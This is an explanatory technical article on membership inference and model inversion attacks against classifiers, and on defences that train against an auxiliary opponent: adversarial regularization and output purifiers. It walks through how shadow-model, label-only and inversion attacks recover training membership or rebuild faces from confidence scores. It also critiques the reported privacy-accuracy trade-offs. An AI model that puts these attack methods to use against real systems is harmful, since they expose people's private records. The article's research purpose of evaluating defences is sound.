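# Training defences against membership inference with an auxiliary opponent, and how they fare against adaptive attackers

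## What a model's outputs reveal about its data

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in a machine learning model's training data. In a model inversion attack, as the term is used here, the attacker tries to rebuild an input, such as a photograph of a face, from the scores a model returned for it. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, class both as attacks that use a model to recover information about data.

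In one family of defences against membership inference, the defender trains a second model, the auxiliary opponent, to carry out the attack, and trains the defence until that opponent does badly. Much of the dispute over these defences concerns how they perform against attacks other than the opponent's. To follow it, readers need to know what a model returns and what an attacker can do with it.

### Scores, and why they differ for members

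A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. For example, it might sort patients by the procedure they are likely to need. For each input, it returns a confidence vector, which lists a probability for every class. The probabilities add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the predicted label. The target classifier is the one under attack. Records in its training set are called members, and all other records are called non-members.

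Training adjusts the classifier to reduce its errors on the members, which are the records in its training set. Past a certain point the classifier overfits. It learns the quirks of individual members along with the general pattern, so it does better on them than on new records from the same population. In *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018), a classifier trained on shopping records correctly labelled 100% of its members and 80.1% of the test records.

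The difference also shows in the probabilities. Yang, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Model Inversion and Membership Inference Attacks via Prediction Purification*, plotted the confidence vectors for one class of the same shopping data, class 29. Members received a very high probability for class 29. Among non-members, classes 54 and 70 drew similarly high probabilities, and those were the classes with which the classifier most often confused them. Some invented numbers make the pattern concrete:

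- A member: 0.98 for class 29, with the remaining 0.02 spread evenly over the other 99 classes.
- A non-member: 0.41 for class 29, 0.30 for class 54 and 0.22 for class 70, with 0.07 spread over the rest.

The model labels both records correctly, but its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the true class, is 0.02 for the member and 0.89 for the non-member. The normalized entropy, $-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ for $k$ classes, measures how spread out the probabilities are, from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for an even spread. It is about 0.04 for the member and 0.34 for the non-member. An attacker who can compute either quantity has some evidence of which record was in the training data.

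Overfitting does not explain all of the leakage. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) used commercial services from Google and Amazon to train classifiers on 10,000 shopping records. One Amazon model was 100% accurate on its training records and 50.4% accurate on test records, while the Google model was 99.9% and 65.6% accurate. The Google model was less overfitted but leaked more. The attack's precision, the share of records it labelled as training records that were in fact training records, had a median across classes of 0.94 for the Google model and 0.84 for the Amazon one. Shokri and colleagues concluded that a model's type and structure also affect how much it retains about its training records.

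### Why membership can be sensitive

The attacker in these studies already holds the record and wants to know only whether it was in the training set. Membership alone can reveal private information. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, 2020) gives the standard example of a hospital, where anyone whose record is in the training set was once a patient. Shokri and colleagues add that if the model concerns a single disease, membership can reveal that the person has it.

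How often a real attacker could establish this is in dispute. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, examined 61 pairings of a published attack with a dataset. Only 37 came with enough information to judge overfitting, and in 27 of those the target's training accuracy exceeded its test accuracy by more than ten percentage points. They also object to the usual test, in which half the records are members. Suppose that a share $p$ of the records an attacker examines are members. Precision is then

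$$\frac{p \times \text{TPR}}{p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}},$$

where TPR is the share of members that the attack flags and FPR is the share of non-members that it flags by mistake. An early attack on an image classifier flagged 99% of members and about 3% of non-members. With equal numbers of each, its precision was 97%. With one member in ten records, it falls to 78%.

Jebreel and colleagues conclude that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions, partly because they require near-certainty before counting a disclosure as real. That standard is strict, since an insurer whose suspicion about a stranger's illness rises from 10% to 78% has learned a good deal, even if the stranger can still deny it. Their point about overfitting is harder to dismiss, because the image classifier in this example was right on only about a fifth of its test images and nobody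 would deploy it.

### The datasets

The same few datasets recur throughout this research.

| Dataset | One record | Records | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | One shopper's purchases, as 600 yes-or-no features | 197,324 | 100 shopping styles |
| Texas100 | One hospital stay, as 6,170 yes-or-no features | 67,330 | 100 most frequent procedures |
| CIFAR-10 | A colour image, 32 × 32 pixels | 60,000 | 10 kinds of object |
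| CIFAR-100 | A colour image, 32 × 32 pixels | 60,000 | 100 kinds of object |
| FaceScrub530 | A photograph of a face, 64 × 64 pixels | 48,579 | 530 people |

Shokri and colleagues made Purchase100 and Texas100 by simplifying a public set of shopping histories and the hospital discharge data that the Texas health department publishes. The Purchase100 classes are clusters that an algorithm found in the data. Texas100 is the closest of these datasets to the hospital example, since its records cover diagnoses, procedures and causes of injury, including suicide and drug misuse. The CIFAR sets are standard benchmarks of public images, so membership in them is not sensitive. FaceScrub530 is smaller than the original list of 100,000 web addresses because many links were dead, and Yang, Chang and Liang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, could download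 only 48,579 of the images.

Two papers can use the same dataset and still report figures that are not comparable. On Purchase100, Shokri and colleagues trained their own network on 10,000 records and reached 67% test accuracy. Nasr and colleagues trained a deeper network on 20,000 records and reached 80.1%. Yang, Shao and colleagues followed the Nasr setup, also with 20,000 records, and report 84.4%. These classifiers overfit to different degrees, so an attacker can learn different amounts about membership from each before any defence is applied.

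### The shadow-model attack

An attacker who wants to learn how members' vectors differ from those of non-members faces an obvious obstacle, which is not knowing who the members are. Shokri and colleagues got around it by training imitations of the target classifier, called shadow models, on data that the attacker chooses. The attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker gathers records that resemble the target's training data and trains several shadow models on them, with the same learning algorithm or the same commercial service as the target if possible.
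2. The attacker queries each shadow model with its own training records and with an equal number of records that it never saw. The first group of confidence vectors gets the label "in" and the second group the label "out".
3. On these labelled vectors the attacker trains an attack classifier, which takes a confidence vector and returns "in" or "out". Shokri and colleagues trained a separate one for each class, because vectors look different from class to class.
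4. The attacker queries the target classifier with the record in question and passes the resulting vector to the attack classifier.

The method relies on similar models, trained similarly on similar data, treating their own members alike. It works even when the shadow models' training data is a fairly poor imitation of the target's. Against the Google model for Purchase100, precision was 0.935 when the shadow models trained on real shopping records. It was 0.795 when the attacker knew only how common each purchase was and drew synthetic records from those frequencies. An attacker with no data could start from random records and alter them until the target classified them with confidence, using about 156 queries per synthetic record. Precision was then 0.896, though the attack found only about half of the members. The number of classes mattered more. When Shokri and colleagues divided the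 same shopping data into two classes instead of a hundred, precision fell to 0.505, barely better than guessing.

Shokri and colleagues used between 10 and 100 shadow models, depending on the dataset. In *ML-Leaks*, Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2018) cut this to one, for an attacker who knows the target's algorithm and settings and has data from the same distribution as the target's. But *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) says that an effective attack typically requires many shadow models, and Jebreel and colleagues report 32 to 256 for one of the strongest current attacks. When Nasr and colleagues tested their own defence, they assumed an attacker who already knows part of the training set (for Purchase100, 5,000 of the 20,000 members). Such an attacker can train directly on the target's outputs and needs no shadow models.

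The usual measure of success is attack accuracy, the share of correct guesses on a set with equal numbers of members and non-members. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh one. The attacker has to guess which it received. An attack accuracy of 50% is therefore no better than random guessing.

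Papers compute attack accuracy in different ways. Nasr and colleagues give a formula that averages the probability the attack classifier assigns to the correct answer. A classifier that returned 0.6 for every member and 0.4 for every non-member would score 60% by that formula, even though labelling every record above 0.5 a member would classify them all correctly. Attack accuracy is also an average over records, so it can be near 50% even when a few people are badly exposed. More recent work therefore reports how many members an attack can identify while mislabelling very few non-members as members.

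### Rebuilding an input from its scores

Unlike membership inference, model inversion threatens someone who submitted an input to the classifier and whose scores the attacker then obtained, perhaps because the person posted them online. The attack does not depend on whether that input was in the training set.

Earlier inversion methods searched for an image that would produce a given output, following the classifier's gradients, the derivatives that show how a small change in the image would change the scores. That requires access to the classifier's internals, and on large networks the result often looks like nothing in particular. Yang, Chang and Liang instead trained a second network to run the classifier backwards, which takes only the ability to send queries:

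1. The attacker collects an auxiliary set of inputs of the same general kind. Against a classifier for the 530 people in FaceScrub530, they used 195,727 photographs of other celebrities, after removing everyone who appeared in both collections.
2. The attacker sends each photograph to the target classifier and records the confidence vector that comes back.
3. The attacker trains an inversion model to turn each vector back into the photograph that produced it, by minimizing the pixel-by-pixel difference between the two.
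4. The attacker feeds the victim's vector to the inversion model, which returns a reconstructed face.

The third step minimizes the average of $\lVert G(F(a)) - a \rVert^2$ over images $a$ from the auxiliary set, where $F$ is the target classifier and $G$ is the inversion model.

A set of 530 probabilities about 530 particular people can describe someone else's face, because a stranger resembles some of the 530 more than others and the pattern of small probabilities reflects those resemblances. Yang, Chang and Liang got better images by first taking logarithms of the probabilities, which spreads the small values out again. The auxiliary images have to be of roughly the right kind. An inversion model trained on CIFAR-10's aeroplanes and frogs reconstructed faces poorly.

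Many services return only the top few scores. If only the two largest are kept, (0.6, 0.05, 0.06, 0.2, 0.09) becomes (0.6, 0, 0, 0.2, 0). An inversion model trained on full vectors produces meaningless images from such truncated input. When Yang, Chang and Liang adapted the attack by truncating the training vectors in the same way, it worked again. With 10 of the 530 scores, it produced recognizable faces, although they tended towards a generic frontal view, even where the original photograph showed a profile.

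### What the attacker can see and know

Most work on these defences assumes black-box access, meaning the attacker can send inputs and see the outputs but cannot look inside the model. The model may return the full confidence vector, a few of its largest entries or only the label.

Returning only labels deprives the attacker of much information, but not all. Against a network for Purchase100, Shokri and colleagues' attack was right 92% of the time with the full vector, 89% with the top class and its probability, and 66% with just the label. For the Texas hospital data, it was right 83% of the time with the full vector and 73% with the label. An attacker who sees only labels can still use the classifier's mistakes, which differ between members and non-members. The simplest label-only attack, the gap attack, calls a record a member whenever the classifier labels it correctly, and so beats chance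 by half the difference between training and test accuracy. More refined versions, which *Discard the Dross and Select the Essential* (2026) surveys, alter the input slightly and check whether the label changes, or estimate how far the record lies from the point where its label would change. Label-only attacks have become more important with language models because, as *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) notes, many commercial services do not return scores.

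White-box access gives the attacker the model itself, including its weights, internal activations and exact gradients (*LeakBoost*, 2026). Song and Mittal found that existing white-box attacks had only a small advantage over well-tuned attacks that used just the outputs.

Attackers differ in what they know about the defence as well as in their access. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and designs or retrains the attack accordingly, which shadow models make straightforward. Yang, Shao and colleagues, whose defence is a network that rewrites confidence vectors before users see them, tested it against an attacker who trains a network of the same kind and then trains the attack classifier on the rewritten vectors. A non-adaptive attacker trains only on undefended vectors, so a failure against the defended target may show only that the vectors have changed.

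### Training two networks against each other

The defences take their training method from generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) as a way of producing artificial data. One network, the generator $G$, turns random noise $z$ into samples. The other, the discriminator $D$, receives real and generated samples and estimates the probability that each is real. Training alternates between one or more steps that improve the discriminator's estimates and a step that changes the generator to make them worse. The objective is $\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$, where $x$ is a real sample. In the ideal case, the generated samples end up with exactly the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator returns ½ for every sample. A defence against membership inference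 can use the same method with members' and non-members' confidence vectors in place of generated and real samples, so that ½ means the discriminator cannot tell them apart. The proof that training reaches this point assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that is optimal at every step. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) warns that the result depends on convexity and does not apply to deep networks in practice, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point about the general conditions for convergence. If a discriminator stays at ½ in a real training run, the vectors may therefore hold no trace of membership, or the discriminator may have failed to detect it.

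## Training a classifier to fool a membership discriminator

Adversarial regularization trains the target classifier alongside a membership discriminator, a second network trained to recognise members of the training set from the classifier's confidence vectors. It penalises the classifier when the discriminator succeeds. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr introduced the method in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, and Wang and Luan still list it in their 2026 survey of defences.

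The defender releases a classifier first, so the attacker can study it and tailor an attack to it. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence built against one particular attack will eventually break, so the defender should train against the strongest attack on the current classifier and update that attack as the classifier changes. They object that returning fewer scores, or using ordinary methods against overfitting, provides no guarantee of privacy. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the trained model, does provide a guarantee but often greatly reduces accuracy. They attribute this loss partly to the guarantee covering every training set the defender might have had, as well as the actual one.

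### The discriminator and the objective

The target classifier $f$ takes a record $x$, whose true class is $y$, and returns a confidence vector $f(x)$. The discriminator $h(x, y, f(x))$ estimates the probability that $x$ is a member of the classifier's training set $D$. The defender trains the discriminator on members from $D$ and non-members from a reference set $D'$, which the defender draws from the same population and keeps out of $D$.

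The discriminator's gain measures how well it separates the two:

$$G_{f,D,D'}(h) = \frac{1}{2|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log h(x,y,f(x)) \;+\; \frac{1}{2|D'|}\sum_{(x',y')\in D'}\log\bigl(1-h(x',y',f(x'))\bigr).$$

A perfect discriminator, which returns 1 for every member and 0 for every reference record, has a gain of 0. One that always returns ½ has a gain of $-\log 2$, or about −0.69. Confident mistakes lower the gain further.

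The network that Nasr and colleagues built takes the 100 probabilities in one branch and the true class in another, and a third part combines their results. It never receives the record itself, although the notation includes $x$. The class input lets the discriminator learn that the same vector can suggest a training-set member for one class but not for another. A single network can therefore serve all 100 classes, whereas the original shadow-model attack used a separate attack classifier for each class.

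The defender's objective is

$$\min_f \Bigl( L_D(f) + \lambda \max_h G_{f,D,D'}(h) \Bigr),$$

where $L_D(f)$ is the average classification loss on the training set. The inner maximum finds the best discriminator against a given classifier. The outer minimum looks for a classifier that predicts well and against which even that best discriminator has a low gain. Both parts are necessary, because a classifier that returned the same vector for every input would leak nothing and be useless.

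$\lambda$ sets how much classification loss the defender will accept for a given fall in the gain. For example, the classifier might give a member a probability of 0.98 for its true class, and the discriminator might return 0.9 for that member. If the classifier lowered its probability to 0.70, the discriminator might return only 0.5. The classification loss would rise from 0.02 to 0.36, and $\log h$ would fall from −0.11 to −0.69. With $\lambda = 3$, the sum of the loss and $\lambda \log h$ drops from −0.30 to −1.72, so training favours the less confident answer. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the sum rises from 0.01 to 0.29, so the classifier stays at 0.98.

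A regularizer is a term added to the classification loss to discourage overfitting. The common L2 regularizer, for example, adds the sum of the squared weights. Adversarial regularization gets its name because it adds the discriminator's gain as a penalty in the same place.

### The training algorithm

Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so the algorithm alternates between small improvements to each side, as in a generative adversarial network:

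1. Draw $m$ records at random from the training set and $m$ from the reference set, and compute the classifier's confidence vector for each.
2. Change the discriminator's weights slightly to increase its gain on these records, leaving the classifier alone.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until the discriminator has had $k$ updates.
4. Draw a fresh batch of $m$ records from the training set.
5. Change the classifier's weights slightly to reduce the batch average of $\ell_i + \lambda \log h_i$, where $\ell_i$ is the classification loss on record $i$ and $h_i$ is the discriminator's output for it, leaving the discriminator alone.
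6. Return to step 1.

In step 5, the discriminator supplies a gradient as well as a score, because it is a differentiable function of the confidence vector. The gradient shows how changing each of the 100 probabilities would raise or lower the estimate of membership, and step 5 uses it to update the classifier's weights. After training, the defender releases only the classifier.

Step 5, the classifier step, does not quite match the objective. The gain has one term for members and one for reference records, each multiplied by ½, but the step as printed keeps only the members' term and omits the ½. Song and Mittal give the same members-only formula when they restate the method. The missing ½ is harmless because it only doubles the effective $\lambda$ on that term.

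The missing reference term matters more, because the same classifier produces the vectors for members and for reference records. In a generative adversarial network, the generator has no influence over the real samples, so leaving their term out of its update changes nothing. Here, the classifier could lower the discriminator's gain by making members' vectors look like non-members' vectors, or by doing the reverse. The printed step directly targets only the members' vectors. Non-members' vectors change as a side effect, because every record passes through the same weights. The step therefore mainly pushes the classifier to be less sure of its training records.

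If the discriminator ends in a sigmoid, the usual function for mapping a score to the range from 0 to 1, the slope of $\log h$ with respect to that score is $1-h$. The slope is 0.5 when the discriminator returns ½ and only 0.02 when it returns 0.98, so the penalty gives the weakest correction for the members that the discriminator recognises most surely. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed the same flattening when they trained generators, and switched to an expression with the same equilibrium but stronger gradients early in training. The algorithm of Nasr and colleagues, as printed, keeps the original form.

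### Why the discriminator should end at one half

The theoretical case for the method has two steps, both adapted from the analysis of generative adversarial networks.

Begin with a fixed classifier. Let $p(v)$ be the probability density of the confidence vector $v$ among members, and $p'(v)$ its density among non-members. Whatever number $h$ the discriminator returns for $v$, that vector contributes

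$$\tfrac12\bigl[p(v)\log h + p'(v)\log(1-h)\bigr]$$

to the expected gain. The derivative with respect to $h$ is zero when $p(v)/h = p'(v)/(1-h)$, and solving for $h$ gives the best possible answer,

$$h^*(v) = \frac{p(v)}{p(v)+p'(v)}.$$

If a certain kind of output vector occurs for 30% of members and 10% of non-members, the best discriminator returns 0.75 for it. An ideal attacker therefore only needs to compare how often each group produces that kind of vector.

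The full derivation also includes how likely the record itself is inside and outside the training set, which an attacker might know from elsewhere. Nasr and colleagues leave this factor out, reasoning that members and non-members come from the same population. In the July 2018 preprint, they also assume that the attacker does not know the population's distribution. In the version published that October at CCS, a computer security conference, they instead restrict the result to attacks that use only the classifier's predictions.

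Now let the classifier respond. Putting $h^*$ back into the gain gives

$$\max_h G_f(h) = -\log 2 + \mathrm{JS}(p, p'),$$

where $\mathrm{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is never negative and is zero only when they are identical. Among classifiers with the same classification loss, the gain is therefore lowest when $p = p'$. At that point $h^*(v) = \tfrac12$ for every vector, and an attacker who sees only the predictions can do no better than toss a coin.

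This shows where the best solution lies. To show that training reaches it, Nasr and colleagues rely on the convergence result from Goodfellow and colleagues. That result assumes unlimited capacity, a discriminator that is optimal at every step, and updates that each make a small improvement to the output distribution itself. Real training instead adjusts the weights that produce that distribution. The argument also assumes that the reference set is a representative sample of the non-members.

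Nasr and colleagues were slightly more cautious in the published paper than in the preprint. The preprint's abstract describes models that "provably achieve membership privacy". The published abstract drops "provably". They also added a paragraph to the theoretical section conceding that gradient descent cannot provably find the optimal discriminator, and pointing instead to how well the method performs against known attacks. The published conclusion still claims that the mechanism guarantees privacy against the strongest inference attack, so that claim depends heavily on the experiments.

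### The original experiments

Nasr and colleagues tested four classifiers on three datasets. They used a four-layer fully connected network for Purchase100, a five-layer one for Texas100, and the image classifiers AlexNet and DenseNet for CIFAR-100. DenseNet was the more accurate of the two image classifiers, and both already included a standard measure against overfitting.

| Dataset | λ | Training set | Members known to the attacker | Reference set | Non-members known to the attacker |
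|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | 3 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Texas100 | 2 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The attacker knows a quarter to a half of the training set, trains an attack network on the classifier's outputs for those records, and tries to identify the rest. Nasr and colleagues describe only one design for such a network, which is the same as the discriminator's.

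| Classifier | Training accuracy, undefended → defended | Test accuracy, undefended → defended | Attack accuracy, undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | 100% → 92.2% | 80.1% → 76.5% | 67.6% → 51.6% |
| Texas100 | 81.6% → 55.0% | 51.9% → 47.5% | 63.0% → 51.0% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 99.0% → 66.3% | 44.7% → 43.6% | 53.2% → 50.7% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 100% → 80.3% | 70.6% → 67.6% | 54.5% → 51.0% |

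All four attacks ended within two percentage points of chance. Test accuracy fell by between 1.1 points (AlexNet) and 4.4 points (Texas100), and the larger figure is slightly above the "less than 4%" in the published abstract. The preprint and the published version have the same results tables, but the preprint's discussion gives DenseNet's drop as 3.7 points where the table implies 3.0.

Training accuracy fell much further than test accuracy, as expected from a penalty that acts on members. The gap between the two shrank from 29.7 points to 7.5 on Texas100, but only from 19.9 to 15.7 on Purchase100. The classifier is still right clearly more often on members than on non-members, and later attackers exploited this difference.

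The attack accuracies in these results are averages of the probability given to the correct answer, not counts of correct guesses with a cut-off at ½. The two figures can differ widely when the probabilities are close to ½, and the defence tries to push them there. Suppose an attack network returns 0.59 for half of the records and 0.41 for the other half, and these probabilities are accurate, so that 59% of the records in the first group are members and 41% of those in the second. The average probability on the correct answer is $0.59^2 + 0.41^2$, or 51.6%, the same as the figure for the defended Purchase100 classifier. An attacker who called every record above ½ a member and the rest non-members would be right 59% of the time. Nasr and colleagues do not report the count, so the example shows only that the gap could be this large.

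A further problem with the CIFAR-100 results is that the attack was weak even against undefended classifiers. The undefended AlexNet classified 99% of its training images correctly and 44.7% of its test images. The gap attack, which labels a record a member if the classifier gets it right, would therefore have been correct about 77% of the time, and about 65% of the time against DenseNet. The attack network scored 53.2% and 54.5%. When an attack does worse than such a simple rule on an undefended classifier, its failure on a defended one is weak evidence for the defence. The experiment also needed more images than CIFAR-100 has. Of the 60,000 images, 50,000 went into training. The remaining 10,000 had to supply 5,000 reference images, 5,000 non-members for training the attacker and further non-members for testing the attack, so some of these groups must overlap.

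Nasr and colleagues also compared the classifier's outputs for members and non-members directly. They plotted the distribution of the true class's probability for each group and measured the largest vertical distance between the two curves. With the defence, this distance fell from 0.34 to 0.02 on Purchase100, from 0.25 to 0.05 on Texas100 and from 0.56 to 0.06 for DenseNet. The largest distance for normalized entropy fell from 0.30 to 0.03 on Purchase100. They describe the reductions as one to two orders of magnitude, but the largest distances fell by factors of between 5 and 17. These comparisons are useful supporting evidence because they do not depend on an attack network, but they pool all the classes and could therefore hide a difference within a single class. In plots of the full output vectors for class 50 of Purchase100, the undefended classifier gave members a probability close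 to 1 for that class, while the defended classifier spread the probability over many classes for both members and test records.

The defence also slows training, because there are two networks to train. On a single graphics card, according to a table that appears only in the published version, training took an hour instead of half an hour for Purchase100 and for Texas100, six hours instead of one for AlexNet, and ten hours instead of three for DenseNet.

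### Adjusting λ, and the comparison with L2 regularization

On Purchase100, Nasr and colleagues varied $\lambda$ and separately tried L2 regularization at several strengths. The attack network was the same throughout.

| Setting | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 80.1% | 67.6% |
| Adversarial, λ = 1 | 98.7% | 78.3% | 57.0% |
| Adversarial, λ = 2 | 96.7% | 77.4% | 55.0% |
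| Adversarial, λ = 3 | 92.2% | 76.5% | 51.8% |
| Adversarial, λ = 10 | 76.3% | 70.1% | 50.6% |
| L2, factor 0.001 | 86% | 81.3% | 60% |
| L2, factor 0.005 | 74% | 70.2% | 56% |
| L2, factor 0.01 | 34% | 32.1% | 50.6% |

(For $\lambda = 3$, the attack figure is 51.8% here and 51.6% in the main results. Nasr and colleagues use both.)

The first part of the protection requires only a small loss of test accuracy. Moving from no defence to $\lambda = 1$ lowers attack accuracy by 10.6 points and test accuracy by 1.8 points. Moving from $\lambda = 3$ to $\lambda = 10$ lowers attack accuracy by another 1.2 points and test accuracy by 6.4.

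Nasr and colleagues stress that at near-complete protection their method keeps more than twice the test accuracy of L2 regularization, 76.5% against 32.1%. Those two settings have slightly different attack accuracies, but the advantage remains when attack accuracy is equal. With $\lambda = 10$, their method matches the strongest L2 setting's attack accuracy of 50.6% and has a test accuracy of 70.1%. The advantage also holds in the middle of the range, where $\lambda = 2$ gives higher test accuracy and lower attack accuracy than an L2 factor of 0.005.

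For a defender who wants only modest protection, L2 regularization is the better choice on the results in the table. A factor of 0.001 cut the attack accuracy to 60% and raised test accuracy to 81.3%, above that of the undefended classifier. Some of the leakage in the baseline came from overfitting that a competent developer would have reduced anyway. Nasr and colleagues did not report results for mild L2 combined with adversarial regularization on Purchase100. They also did not compare their method with stopping training earlier, which Song and Mittal later did.

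### The reference set

The size of the reference set turns out to matter about as much as $\lambda$. With the training set fixed at 20,000 Purchase100 records and $\lambda$ at 3, Nasr and colleagues found the following:

| Reference records | Attack accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 59.2% | 80.0% |
| 5,000 | 52.8% | 77.4% |
| 10,000 | 52.4% | 76.8% |
| 20,000 | 51.6% | 76.5% |
| 30,000 | 50.6% | 76.4% |

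They explain the trend by saying that a larger set represents the population better. With 1,000 reference records, the classifier performed almost as if it had no defence, keeping nearly full test accuracy and much of the leakage. One likely reason is that a discriminator trained repeatedly on the same 1,000 records can learn their particular vectors. The classifier then trains against a discriminator that recognises those records better than it recognises non-members in general.

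Using 5,000 reference records gives most of the benefit, but even that sets aside labelled data that the classifier never trains on directly. The records need correct class labels because the discriminator takes the label as an input. A defender with 40,000 labelled shopping records could instead train on all of them, which would normally reduce overfitting and improve accuracy. The undefended classifier in these experiments had only 20,000, so the 3.6-point accuracy loss on Purchase100 leaves out whatever the other 20,000 would have added.

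### What the defence cost in other hands

Others who trained classifiers this way usually lost more test accuracy than the original paper reported. Song and Mittal, who followed the same procedure on the same two tabular datasets, came closest to the original figures. Their test accuracy fell from 80.9% to 76.6% on Purchase100 (4.3 points) and from 52.3% to 46.4% on Texas100 (5.9 points).

The same values of $\lambda$ had different effects on other data. Lomnitz, Lopatina and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing audio membership inference attack accuracy to chance*, trained a network to identify speakers from three-second clips of LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech. Without a defence, the network's test accuracy was 95.0% and a shadow-model attack was right 87.9% of the time. The attack was still right 81.2% of the time with $\lambda = 1$ and 80.6% with $\lambda = 2$. Its accuracy fell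 substantially only at $\lambda = 3$, to 63.4%, but test accuracy also fell, to 80.4%. Lomnitz and colleagues call the effect on performance minor, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of 14.6 points.

In Lomnitz and colleagues' results at $\lambda = 3$, the attack found only 30% of the members, but 93.6% of the records it flagged were members. A speaker whose clip it flagged therefore had little protection, even though the overall figure looked close to chance. They did not try the method on their second, noisier dataset because it added so much training time.

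Small training sets seem to worsen the trade-off between privacy and accuracy. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) reports that classifiers trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images had test accuracies between 20% and 45%, depending on $\lambda$, and below 35% whenever $\lambda$ was 3 or more. A defender therefore cannot reuse $\lambda$ from the original experiments and expect a similar loss of accuracy. It has to be tuned for each dataset, which means training the classifier several times.

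Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2019), one of whom co-invented the method, judged in *Membership Privacy for Machine Learning Models Through Knowledge Transfer* that adversarial regularization either fails to stop the attack or reduces accuracy too much. Using a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, as in the original experiments, they brought the attack's accuracy down to 53.7%, but the classifier then labelled only 33.6% of test images correctly, compared with 67.6% originally. They assumed a stronger attacker, who can inspect the model's weights and knows half of the training set. They were also promoting their own replacement, which reached 65.3% test accuracy at similar risk. Even so, the contrast suggests that the small loss of accuracy in the original results depended heavily on the attack used to measure the protection.

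## Rewriting a classifier's outputs, with an inversion model or a discriminator as opponent

A purifier is a second, smaller network that rewrites a trained classifier's confidence vectors before users see them. Unlike adversarial regularization, it leaves the classifier unchanged. Yang, Shao and colleagues designed one in 2020 to defend against both membership inference and model inversion. Ziqi Yang then led a redesign, *Purifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which dropped the auxiliary opponents and added a way to disguise members' labels. Wang and Luan list changes to a model's outputs as one of three current kinds of defence against inversion, alongside privacy measures during training and the detection of inversion-like queries.

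The case for rewriting a classifier's outputs is that users mostly want the label and a rough confidence level, while the smaller probabilities add little for them and mainly help an attacker.

### Copying vectors through a narrow network

The purifier $G$ is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrower middle layer. This layer has four units for CIFAR-10's ten probabilities, ten for Purchase100's 100, and 200 for FaceScrub530's 530. A network this narrow cannot copy every possible vector exactly, so it learns the regularities of the vectors it trains on.

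With $F$ as the fixed target classifier, the basic objective is

$$L_1(G) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathcal{R}(G(F(x)), F(x)) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(G(F(x)), \hat{y}(x))\bigr],$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the distance between two vectors, $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\hat{y}(x)$ is the label that $F$ predicted. The distance term keeps the rewritten vector close to the original, and the cross-entropy term keeps the same class on top. The cross-entropy term also rewards certainty. If the classifier gave its top class 0.41, raising that to 0.80 would cut the term from 0.89 to 0.22, so $G$ has a reason to sharpen hesitant answers.

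Because $\hat{y}(x)$ is the classifier's own prediction, $G$ learns to preserve the classifier's mistakes. The gap attack therefore works about as well as before. On Purchase100, its accuracy was 57.96% without the purifier and 57.90% with it. Yang, Shao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding ordinary regularization.

To protect membership, the defender trains $G$ only on the reference set, so it learns only non-members' vectors. The defender hopes $G$ will then make any vector, including a member's, look like a non-member's.

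### An inversion model as the opponent

Against model inversion, the defender trains $G$ together with an inversion model $H$, which tries to rebuild the input from the rewritten vector. $H$ has the attacker's own objective, to minimize $\mathcal{R}(x, H(G(F(x))))$. The purifier tries to raise that same error while keeping its own basic loss low:

$$\min_G \max_H \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[L_1(G) - \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(x, H(G(F(x))))\bigr].$$

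The defender updates the two networks in turn on each small batch and discards $H$ after training. Yang, Shao and colleagues reason that an attacker could not build anything better than $H$, because $H$ has adapted to the purifier throughout training. As with the membership discriminator, this holds only if $H$ is close to the best possible model.

If $\mathcal{R}$ is squared error, it is easy to work out what the best possible inversion model would do. Given a vector $v$, it would return the average of all the inputs that lead to $v$, and the error it could not remove would be

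$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x \mid v]\rVert^2.$$

$G$ can raise this figure only by giving the same vector to inputs that look different. Because the purifier has to keep the predicted label, an attacker can always ignore the rest of the vector and reconstruct the input from the label alone. The best attacker's error therefore cannot exceed the lowest error achievable from the label alone. If an experiment measures a higher error, its inversion model was not the best available.

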